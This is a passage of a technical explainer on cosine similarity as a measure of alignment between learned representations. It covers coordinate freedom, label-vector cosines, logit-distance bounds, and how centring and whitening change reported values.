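# Cosine overlap as a measure of alignment between two sets of learned representations

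## What cosine overlap is and which comparisons use it

Cosine overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows. It ranges from −1, when the arrows point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way, and is 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers use it to judge how similarly two systems represent things. The systems may be two neural networks, two training runs of the same network, or a network and a group of people.

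Most people call cosine overlap "cosine similarity". Writers use "overlap" for several quantities, so a reader who sees a reported overlap of 0.8 first has to find out which two vectors were compared.

### One image as a list of numbers

A representation is the list of numbers a system uses to encode an input. For example, a toy network might take 2×2-pixel images, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, and have a single layer of three units. The first unit adds the two left pixels, and the second adds the two top pixels. The third subtracts the left pixels from the right ones and outputs zero if the result is negative. If an image's left half is fully bright and its right half is black, the units' outputs form the vector (2, 1, 0), which is the network's representation of that image.

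Real networks differ mainly in that they are larger and training determines what each unit computes. The number of coordinates, called the width, d, is often in the hundreds or thousands. A researcher who shows a network n items (images, words, sentences) gets n vectors and stacks them into an n × d grid, with one row per item and one column per unit.

Psychologists can't read off a person's representation in this way, so they build one from behaviour. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues found that the feeling a word carries varies mainly in how pleasant it is, how intense it is, and how much control it suggests. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, rate "heartbreak" on these three scales as the vector (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). This vector describes very little of heartbreak, but the same arithmetic applies to it.

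### The formula

The cosine needs two ingredients. The dot product of vectors u and v multiplies each coordinate of u by the matching coordinate of v and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

The length of a vector comes from Pythagoras, as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates:

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths:

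cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Jurafsky and Martin, for example, represent words by how often other words appear near them in Wikipedia. "Data" appears near "digital" 1,683 times and "computer" appears near it 1,670 times, so the vector for "digital" on those two coordinates is (1683, 1670). The vector for "information" is (3982, 3325). The dot product is 1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325 = 12,254,456, and the lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives a cosine of 0.996, which corresponds to an angle of about five degrees.

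The vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital", but this difference doesn't affect the cosine. Doubling the vector for "digital" to (3366, 3340) doubles both the dot product and the denominator, so the cosine is still 0.996. Multiplying either vector by any positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, while multiplying it by a negative number flips the cosine's sign.

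Ignoring vector length usually suits word counts, because a common word collects larger counts than a rare one whatever the two words mean. But it can also discard information that matters, such as an image's brightness. If the toy image is half as bright, the toy network outputs (1, 0.5, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0). The cosine between these vectors is exactly 1, although one image is darker.

Whether a cosine is low depends on which coordinates are used. Jurafsky and Martin count "cherry" 8 times with "data" and 2 times with "computer", and on those two coordinates its cosine with "digital" is 0.86, which suggests a strong resemblance. Adding a third coordinate, the count with "pie" (442 for "cherry", 5 for "digital"), lowers the cosine to 0.02. Counts are never negative, so cosines between them cannot fall below 0, and they tend to be high when there are few coordinates. The same is true of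 ratings on an all-positive scale. Jurafsky and Martin list "courageous" as (8.0, 5.5, 7.4), and its cosine with "heartbreak" is 0.89.

### Three comparisons under one name

When somebody reports the overlap between two systems, the vectors in the formula may be any of three things.

The most direct comparison takes the cosine between the two systems' representations of the same item. Suppose a second toy network outputs (1, 2, 2) for the half-bright image. The dot product with (2, 1, 0) is 4, the lengths are 3 and about 2.24, and the cosine is 0.60. The two vectors must have the same number of entries, and each item gives one cosine. Researchers usually average these cosines across items. The comparison also works for concepts if each system has one vector per concept, such as its average over many pictures of dogs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network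 Models*, describe a version that rotates one system's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible before taking the cosines. Earlier researchers had used this version to compare embeddings of individual words over time.

A feature-by-feature comparison uses feature directions instead of single items. A feature direction is a fixed vector in a network's space that stands for a property, such as "the left side is bright". The more an item has the property, the further the network's representation of it moves along that direction. Interpretability researchers often extract these directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers compute one cosine for each pair of directions, one from each set, so two sets of 10,000 features yield 100 million cosines, and they have to decide which of these count as matches.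 Psychologists compute the same quantity, called Tucker's congruence coefficient, when they compare the dimensions found in two groups of people.

One can also describe a feature or a single unit by its activity across the items, which gives a vector with n entries instead of d. Klabunde and colleagues include one such measure, which pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other and averages the correlations between their activities. The correlation between two vectors is their cosine after subtracting each vector's average from its entries.

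The remaining comparison uses similarity tables. For each system, the researcher scores how similar the representations are for every pair of items. Suppose one network's scores are 0.9 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and car, and 0.1 for dog and car, while another's are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Treated as vectors, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.99. This single number covers the whole set of items. The two networks can differ in width because each table has one entry per pair of items, regardless of how many coordinates the representations have. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) are the best-known methods of this type. They can use the cosine both to fill in each table and to compare the two tables.

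These three numbers measure different things, but "overlap" can refer to any of them. Recent papers use the word even more broadly. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses "representation overlap" for the cosine between the vectors of two tokens (words or pieces of words) inside a single language model. Most of the cosines were positive across about 5,000 pairs, each with one token from a maths problem and one from a general-knowledge question.

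In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), the "feature overlap ratio" is the number of features two systems share divided by the square root of the product of their total feature counts. Two systems with 1,000 features each, 700 of them shared, score 0.7. This ratio is also the cosine between two vectors that mark each feature as one if the system has it and zero if it doesn't, because the dot product counts the shared features and each vector's length is the square root of that system's total. Physicists use "overlap" for a normalised dot product between two states of a disordered magnet.

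### Why researchers like it, and what it leaves open

Cosine overlap is appealing largely for practical reasons. The lengths of the vectors cancel, so the result has no units, and network activations in the hundreds can be compared with a person's ratings on a ten-point scale. It takes little computation, about 3d multiplications. The order of the two vectors doesn't matter, and the result is a single number between fixed limits, which is easy to put in a table or plot. Jurafsky and Martin call the cosine the standard way to compare the meanings of words, sentences or documents represented as vectors.

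Researchers in two fields use cosine overlap to compare systems. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, they use it to test whether separately trained models learn the same features. In cognitive science, they use it to test whether people, or people and models, organise the same objects or words in the same way. The two fields have developed largely separately, and each has its own overview of the available measures. Klabunde and colleagues, writing for machine learning, define 53 measures. Some compare internal representations and others compare outputs, and none does best across the tests that researchers have run. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) covers cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning together. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026),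 an interpretability paper, refers readers to both overviews.

Muttenthaler and colleagues break a typical study into five choices: the items, the two systems, what to measure in each system, how to turn the measurements into vectors, and which function compares the vectors. The cosine is one option for that function. In their list of published studies, rank correlations between tables are far more common than plain cosines, although CKA and ordinary correlation, which are both cosines of centred quantities, also appear often.

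Muttenthaler and colleagues consider a measure like the cosine easy to interpret because it has fixed upper and lower limits. Klabunde and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that the limits are clear but the values in between have no obvious meaning. For example, a cosine of 0.95 looks close to perfect but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Their argument is stronger, since almost every reported value lies between the limits.

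Results from real networks are another reason to interpret cosine overlap with care. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) compared pairs of image classifiers that shared an architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. It found no positive correlation between the cosine of an image's representations in the two networks and how closely the image's nearest neighbours matched, although one would be expected if the item-by-item cosine tracked likeness.

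Table comparisons avoid some of the difficulties of comparing vectors directly, but their scores are no easier to interpret. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used a rank correlation between tables to compare the way speech models arrange vowels with the vowels' measured acoustics. Trained speech and audio models scored about 0.90, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33. Without the last two baselines, a reader might well have taken a score of 0.50 for a sign of partial agreement.

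Two systems can also be alike by one measure and different by another, with both results correct. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that both carry signals A and B. One devotes 99% of its neurons to A and 1% to B, and the other does the reverse. A researcher who fits a linear map from one system to the other will find them identical, since each contains everything the other does. A researcher who compares their similarity tables with RSA will find them very different, since most of the activity in one carries A and most of the activity in the other carries B. For the same reason, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a rise in one similarity score does not show that two systems are converging in every respect.

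Concluding from a cosine of 0.8 that two systems represent something alike requires showing that the coordinates being compared correspond, that unrelated systems would have scored well below 0.8, and that the formula measures the kind of similarity being claimed.

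## Why the angle between vectors depends on coordinates the model does not fix

Suppose two systems each represent "cat" and "dog" with two numbers. System A has cat at (2, 1) and dog at (1, 3). System B has the same points rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees, with cat at (−1, 2) and dog at (−3, 1). The dot product of the two cat vectors is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, and that of the two dog vectors is 1 × (−3) + 3 × 1 = 0, so the cosine overlap between the systems is 0 for both animals. The two systems still hold the same information, because rotating B back by 90 degrees reproduces A. The cosine between cat and dog is also 0.71 in both systems. If B had been rotated by 180 degrees instead, the overlap would have been −1 for both animals.

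Separately trained models differ in the orientation of their vectors because training starts from random numbers and the training objective often gives the same score to every orientation. *Word Embeddings* (2020) points out that each training run therefore leaves the word vectors in a random orientation, so the cosine between a word's vectors from two runs is not meaningful.

A rotation preserves the angles between items within each system, but many other changes of coordinates alter those angles without changing anything the system computes.

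### Changing the angles without changing the output

Suppose a network's last step multiplies a representation h by a weight matrix W to get the output Wh. Let D be any invertible matrix, meaning that its inverse D⁻¹ undoes its effect. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

For example, suppose two items have the representations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and the weight matrix W is the single row (6, 1). The outputs are 7 and 5. If we triple the first coordinate and divide its weight by three, the representations become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the weights become (2, 1). The outputs are still 7 and 5, but the cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead, with weights (6, 1/3), gives a cosine of −0.8 and the same outputs.

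Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes the new cosine in terms of the old vectors:

cos(Du, Dv) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), where G = DᵀD

If D is a rotation, G is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. Scaling every coordinate by the same number also leaves the cosine unchanged. Every other D changes the angle between some pair of vectors. For a single pair of vectors that don't lie on one line, D can be chosen to give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

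The network uses the dot product between a row of W and a representation, and this stays the same under the change of coordinates because the row is multiplied by D⁻¹ and the representation by D. Feature directions are also multiplied by D, so the angles between a model's features depend on D too.

### Which changes are possible at which layer

Any invertible matrix D can be applied just before a linear readout without changing the model's output, because the readout can be adjusted to undo it. Most layers also contain an elementwise nonlinearity, a function that acts on each unit separately, and this rules out most choices of D. For example, the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Tripling a unit's input triples its ReLU output, so the next layer can undo the change by dividing by three. But if D mixes two units before the ReLU, different values are set to zero, and no later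 matrix can recover the original outputs for every input.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes to the input of each type of nonlinearity are equivalent to linear changes to its output. For ReLU, these changes can reorder the units and multiply each one by its own positive factor. For the sigmoid function, which maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, they can only reorder the units.

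Even the coordinate changes that a ReLU layer allows can alter cosines within one network. The toy network of the previous section represents an image with a bright left half as (2, 1, 0) and one with a bright right half as (0, 1, 2), with a cosine of 0.2. Tripling the second unit changes the vectors to (2, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 2) and raises the cosine to 0.69, yet the next layer can cancel the change by dividing that unit's column of weights by three. Reordering the units preserves all cosines within the network because it rearranges every vector in the same way. It still makes cosines unreliable for comparing the network with another whose units come in a different order.

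Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Godfrey and colleagues found that the same change of coordinates must therefore apply at both ends of the connection, but they found no equivalent rule for layers inside the block that the connection skips.

One experiment on a small image classifier changed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the later layers. As the theory predicts, accuracy recovered much better when the change was a random reordering and rescaling of the units than when it was a random rotation. Another experiment joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, allowing only a reordering and rescaling between them. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, but it fell even less with a general linear map, so two training runs differ in more than the order and scale of their units.

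The nonlinearity also seems to give individual units some meaning. In a standard ResNet-50, an image network with ReLU on its residual outputs, Godfrey and colleagues found that more single units than mixtures of units matched a recognisable concept. This advantage disappeared in networks without that ReLU. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the resulting proposal that a similarity measure should ignore the changes the nonlinearity permits. Plain cosine doesn't, because it can change when one network's units are reordered or when each unit is rescaled separately.

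### One recommender, several sets of cosines

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives the best-known derivation of the problem, using a film recommendation model simple enough to solve exactly. The data are a table X, with one row per user and one column per film, that records who watched what. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each contain one vector of k numbers for every film. A user's vector is the sum of the A-vectors of the films they have watched, and its dot product with a film's B-vector is the predicted score for that film. Practitioners then often use the cosine between two B-vectors to measure how similar two films are, although training involved only dot products.

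Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives. Both ask for a close fit and add a penalty on large numbers, with a strength λ:

Penalty on the product: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With the penalty on the product, A and B appear only as ABᵀ. Let D be an invertible diagonal matrix, which rescales each coordinate by its own factor. Replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ leaves ABᵀ unchanged, so the fit, the penalty and every recommendation stay the same while the cosines between films change. With separate penalties, the same replacement changes the penalty, so D can no longer be chosen freely. The product penalty is of practical interest because it is equivalent to training with random noise on the inputs, and earlier experiments found that it gave better predictions on held-out data than separate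 penalties did.

When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are films, the exact solution is ABᵀ = VSVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors derived from the data, and S is a diagonal matrix of shrinkage factors 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ measures how strongly the data vary along the i-th column of V. The objective does not determine how S is divided between A and B. If all of S goes into A, B = V. The rows of V are also perpendicular, so every film has a cosine of 0 with every other film.

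Two films are enough to see this. Let V have the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and let the shrinkage factors be 0.9 and 0.3. The product VSVᵀ then has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere, so watching a film adds 0.6 to its own score and 0.3 to the other film's. That model is the same however S is divided, but the cosine between the two films is not:

| Where the shrinkage factors go | Film vectors in B (up to a common scale) | Cosine between the films |
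|---|---|---|
| All in A | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| Half in each | (√0.9, √0.3) and (√0.9, −√0.3) | 0.5 |
| All in B | (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.3) | 0.8 |

Steck and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true clusters. They generated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with some items far more popular than others, and trained models with 50 coordinates per item. Three reasonable choices of D gave very different similarities between items, all from a single trained model. The model with separate penalties gave different similarities again. They presented these results as images of the cosine tables and gave no error scores, so the simulation shows that the choice matters but not how badly each version misses the clusters.

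Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) made this argument before its best-known version appeared. Their paper, *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, covers word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods that learn a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. The fit of these methods depends only on the products of the word vectors with a matching set of context vectors, so any invertible matrix can be applied to the word vectors without affecting the fit, as long as the context vectors are changed to compensate. Setting aside rotations and uniform scaling, which preserve cosines, Carrington and colleagues found that d(d + 1)/2 − 1 free parameters remain. For vectors with 300 coordinates, that is 45,149 parameters that can change the cosines without affecting the fit. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing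 two sets of word vectors through the probabilities they give for words occurring together, which these transformations leave unchanged.

Carrington and colleagues also showed that a model's agreement with human judgements depends partly on how its coordinates are scaled, which its training objective does not fix. For word2vec vectors, the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings of 353 word pairs was 0.70. Multiplying each of the 300 coordinates by a tuned factor raised it to 0.80, and on a harder set of 999 pairs the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.58. Some of the gain is surely overfitting, because they tuned the factors on the same pairs they used for scoring, and they acknowledged that a fair test would need separate data. But random factors also changed the scores a good deal.

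### How much the cosines move in a neural network

Cain tried the substitution on two small neural networks: a two-layer network for images of handwritten digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each network, Cain multiplied the last hidden representations by a matrix D and corrected the classifier with D⁻¹. The predictions stayed the same on every test image, but the cosine between two images' representations changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

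Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.72, which is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 neighbours, so the change replaced about 1.6 out of ten, or 16%. Cain overstated the effect by subtracting the overlap from 1 and reporting that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed.

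The size of the effect depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. Cain varied the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch on the CIFAR-10 network. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation, so the cosines and nearest neighbours stay the same. At a ratio of 20, the average cosine changed by 0.08, and 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour.

The predictions stayed the same, as the algebra guarantees. The experiment measures the distortion, but only for matrices that Cain chose, at the one place in the network where every invertible matrix is possible. It doesn't show that two ordinary training runs differ by a stretch of 20 or any other amount. Cain suggests reporting cosines in an agreed set of coordinates, for example after whitening, which gives every direction equal variance.

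### What cosines between label vectors say about predictions

The output layer of a classifier has a further freedom. A softmax classifier, a class that includes most language models, stores one vector g(y) for every possible label y, such as each token in the vocabulary. It turns an input x into a representation f(x), takes the dot product of f(x) with every label vector, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

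p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summing over all labels y′

A cosine of 0.95 between the label vectors for "dog" and "cat" does not imply that the model gives them similar probabilities, as Nielsen (2026) proves in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*. Adding the same vector v to every label vector can change the cosines between them, but it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The shift adds f(x) · v to every score, so the factor exp(f(x) · v) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels.

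Suppose a classifier represents two labels by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. For an input with f(x) = (2, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) to both label vectors moves them to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so their cosine becomes −1 and the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. Adding (1, −2) to the original vectors instead moves them to (2, −2) and (1, −1), so their cosine becomes +1 and the scores remain 2 and 1. The scores differ by 1 in all three models, so the probabilities are the same. Nielsen shows that such shifts exist for any two distinct label vectors, however many labels the model has, but the same shift applies to every label, so it can't set the cosine of each pair independently.

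Centring, which subtracts the average label vector from each one, removes this freedom because the centred vectors are the same whatever v was. With only two labels, they always point in opposite directions, so the centred cosine is −1 for every such classifier and carries no information. With more labels it carries some information, but not the information people want from it. Nielsen gives a centred example with five labels, three of which are (−0.9, 0.3), (−1, 0) and (−0.9, −0.3). The outer two have a cosine of 0.8, yet they can never tie for the highest probability, because any input that scores them equally and positively gives (−1, 0) a higher score. Another pair in the same classifier has a cosine of about −0.6 and can tie for first place. Giving all label vectors length 1 doesn't fix this either. Centring also doesn't remove the freedom to stretch, since an invertible matrix applied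 to the label vectors can still be offset by a matching inverse applied to the inputs.

Nielsen and Grivas (2026) contrast softmax classifiers with sigmoid classifiers in a follow-up ICML workshop paper, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*. A sigmoid classifier decides separately for each label whether it is present, so an image can be both "outdoors" and "dog". In the simplest version, a label is present when its dot product with f(x) is positive. The sign of a dot product doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so the cosines between all pairs of label vectors do determine which combinations of labels the classifier can produce.

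Two labels with a cosine of 1 always appear together, and two with a cosine of −1 never do. For values in between, the possible combinations of labels depend on the whole set of cosines. Three labels with cosines of −0.5 between every pair lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero when rescaled to equal lengths. Their rescaled dot products with any input also add up to zero, so the three can't all be positive at once. If the three cosines are 0 instead, all eight combinations are possible. The cosines can't be worked out from the list of possible combinations, because stretching the space changes the cosines but not the list.

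A softmax classifier ranks label i above label j when f(x) · (g(i) − g(j)) is positive, so the ranking depends on the differences between label vectors, which don't change when the same vector is added to every label vector. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between these differences determine which rankings are possible, but the cosines between the label vectors themselves do not. They show two classifiers with the same cosines between label vectors, one of which can never rank the third class first.

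These results concern label vectors. As Nielsen notes, adding a common vector to the input representations generally changes the probabilities, so the shifting argument does not apply to cosines between inputs, though stretching still affects them.

### Do similar outputs imply similar representations?

The changes of coordinates described so far alter the cosines but leave the outputs the same. Conversely, earlier work showed that if two softmax classifiers of equal width give identical probabilities for every input, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This result requires the representations and the differences between label vectors to each span the whole space, so there must be more labels than coordinates. Language models easily have enough labels. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a far smaller width.

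Real models never produce exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that nearly do. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the probability one of the models assigns to each label. It is zero when the models agree completely. They proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no linear map can bring close together.

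The proof constructs two models with nearly the same output probabilities but differently arranged representations. In the first, the label vectors have equal length and are arranged around a circle, and the representation of each image points towards its own label. The second model shuffles the labels around the circle and moves each cluster of images along with its label. Both models choose the same label for every image, but "cat" may sit next to "dog" in one and next to "truck" in the other. Lengthening all the label vectors makes each model put more of its probability on its top choice, which leaves less for the other labels, where the models disagree. The KL divergence between the models therefore shrinks towards zero, although the representations of the images have not moved.

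In a numerical version, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set of representations into the other, stayed at or below 0.001.

Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations so that they could plot them. Two runs reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the two representations was 0.55. This example shows that equally good models can have different representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly identical probabilities, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, which is not small. In a separate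 experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations from one run to the next, so representations in practical models may differ less than in the theorem's worst case.

KL divergence is barely affected by these differences because it gives almost no weight to improbable labels. If one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photo of a cat and another gives it one in a trillion, this adds almost nothing to the KL divergence between them. But the scores that produce those probabilities differ by about 14, and that difference has to come from the representations.

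Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the scores directly. Scores before the softmax are called logits, and the logit distance, written d_logit, is the root of the average squared difference between two models' centred logits. For representations of width d, they prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (d × μ)

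where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. A small logit distance thus guarantees representations that are nearly linear transforms of each other, provided that the model makes real use of all its coordinates.

KL divergence also bounds the squared logit distance, but only if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ. The bound is 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 labels, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would still allow a squared logit distance of more than 20,000, so the bound is of little practical use.

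The difference matters in distillation, where researchers train a student model to imitate a teacher. In one experiment, the teacher classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and its representations also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence classified 93% of the pictures correctly, slightly more than the teacher. But a linear classifier could read the attributes from their representations only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% by guessing. Their representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.42 with the teacher's. For students trained to match the logits, class accuracy was 92%, attribute accuracy was up to 75%, and the correlation was 0.99. The experiments used image and artificial data, and it is still unknown whether large language models behave the same way.

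A correlation of 0.99, however, means only that some linear map carries one model's representations onto the other's. That map may be the kind of D that distorts cosines, so the cosine need not be 0.99 as well. Both theorems are also limited to the last layer, and no comparable result exists for earlier layers.

### How far training settles the coordinates

One could object that nobody multiplies a trained network by a random matrix. Training produces particular coordinates, and some common components of training favour certain coordinates over others.

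Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is one training choice that fixes the scale of the coordinates. Suppose a film's coordinate in A and its coordinate in B are both 1. Doubling one and halving the other preserves their product but raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 4.25. Penalising A and B separately therefore favours balanced scales, and Steck and colleagues show that the solution is then unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines between films.

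Although this solution is unique, its cosines are not necessarily the right ones, because they depend on the strength of the penalty. For two films with the same V as before and data strengths σ of 4 and 2, the formula of Steck and colleagues gives a cosine of 2/(6 − 2λ), which is 0.40 for λ = 0.5 and 0.67 for λ = 1.5. Tuning λ for better predictions therefore also changes how similar the films appear. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in deep networks, because different layers often have different penalties, but they do not prove this.

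Layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, rescales each vector to a standard size before the next computation, so the vector's length no longer matters. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) therefore argues for finding features partly by cosine, since a plain dot product depends on the length that normalisation removes. Normalisation also restricts which changes of coordinates are possible before it, because stretching the space unevenly alters the lengths by which it divides. But the step usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, and the next layer can undo any change in those factors. Vectors taken after that multiplication can therefore still be rescaled by the free diagonal matrix that Steck and colleagues describe.

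The case for the cosine is strongest for models that use it during training. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem is measuring angles that the objective never constrained. Training that forces every item vector to have length 1 generally rules out an uneven stretch, because the stretch would change those lengths. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions.

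The argument is right in substance, but the proof has a gap. Bouhsine claims that if the vectors span the space, any stretch other than the identity must move some vector off the unit sphere. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 span the plane, yet stretching the two axes by √1.5 and √0.5 leaves both with length 1 and changes the cosine between them from 0 to 0.5. The claim holds when the vectors are varied enough. Adding a third vector at (1, 0), for instance, rules out this stretch.

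CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, is a useful test because its training compares images with captions by cosine but never compares two images. Some researchers therefore suspected that its image-to-image cosines were unreliable. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that correcting for this suspected problem was unnecessary for the best performance in retrieval and in classification from a few examples. Draganov et al. (2024) prove in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* that training with cosine makes vectors grow longer, and that long vectors are slow to train. This drawback doesn't change what a cosine means after training.

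Applying the same rotation to all of CLIP's image and caption vectors preserves every cosine in its training objective, so two runs from different random starts have no reason to end up with the same orientation. The cosines between images within each run may still be usable, but the cosine between one image's vectors in the two runs depends on how the runs happen to be oriented. To compare the runs, a researcher has to either fit a map from one space to the other first or compare the cosines that each run gives for the same pairs of images.

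## How centring, whitening and dominant dimensions change the value

Researchers often subtract the average vector, rescale each coordinate or whiten the whole space before comparing a model's vectors. These steps can change a cosine from 0.9 to 0, so a reported value means little unless the reader knows which steps were applied.

Cosine divides each vector by its length, which usually helps for text. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity measures on nineteen text encoders (models that turn a text into a vector). The plain dot product, which keeps the lengths, agreed least well with human labels. But length can carry information. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, found that six image encoders tend to give typical images longer vectors than unusual ones.

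### Subtracting the mean over items

Suppose every vector in a set contains the same part m, and two items have the vectors m + u and m + v. Suppose also that m, u and v are at right angles to one another and that u and v both have length s. The items then share nothing except m. Their dot product is ‖m‖², because all the other terms are zero, and each vector has length √(‖m‖² + s²). The cosine is therefore

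cos(m + u, m + v) = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

For example, two items could have the vectors m + u and m + v, where every item shares m, and the individual parts u and v are orthogonal and have length 1. If m has length 3, the cosine between the two vectors is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Centring subtracts the average vector over all the items. If the individual parts cancel out over the whole set, that average is m, so centring leaves u and v, whose cosine is 0.

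Language models produce vectors with a large common part. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted this average from the cosines under study. For example, a word's vectors in different sentences seem nearly identical if their average cosine is 0.95, but if random words average 0.99, they are less alike than the vectors of unrelated words. Subtracting a baseline lowers every cosine by the same amount, whereas centring changes the vectors and so can change which pairs look most similar.

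The common part also affects comparisons between features. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped the activations of a small language model into clusters and found that the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. Some sparse autoencoders start training with their feature directions at such centres. If the directions stay near the average activation, two runs can score as similar regardless of what they have learned.

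Researchers comparing two systems centre each one on its own average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) writes this step as HX, where X is a system's n × d grid of representations and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ. Multiplying by H subtracts each column's average from that column. Many brain researchers do the same with voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Before correlating patterns, they subtract each voxel's average response over all conditions, typically for each scanning run separately, as *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) describes.

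The order of centring and length normalisation matters too. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) took the dot products between a language model's output token vectors and a fixed bias vector in the model. Dividing the token vectors by their lengths left the new dot products almost uncorrelated with the original ones. Centring the token vectors first kept the correlation strong.

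### Pearson correlation subtracts a different mean

Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average, which is its row average in the n × d grid. Centring over items subtracts the average of each column instead.

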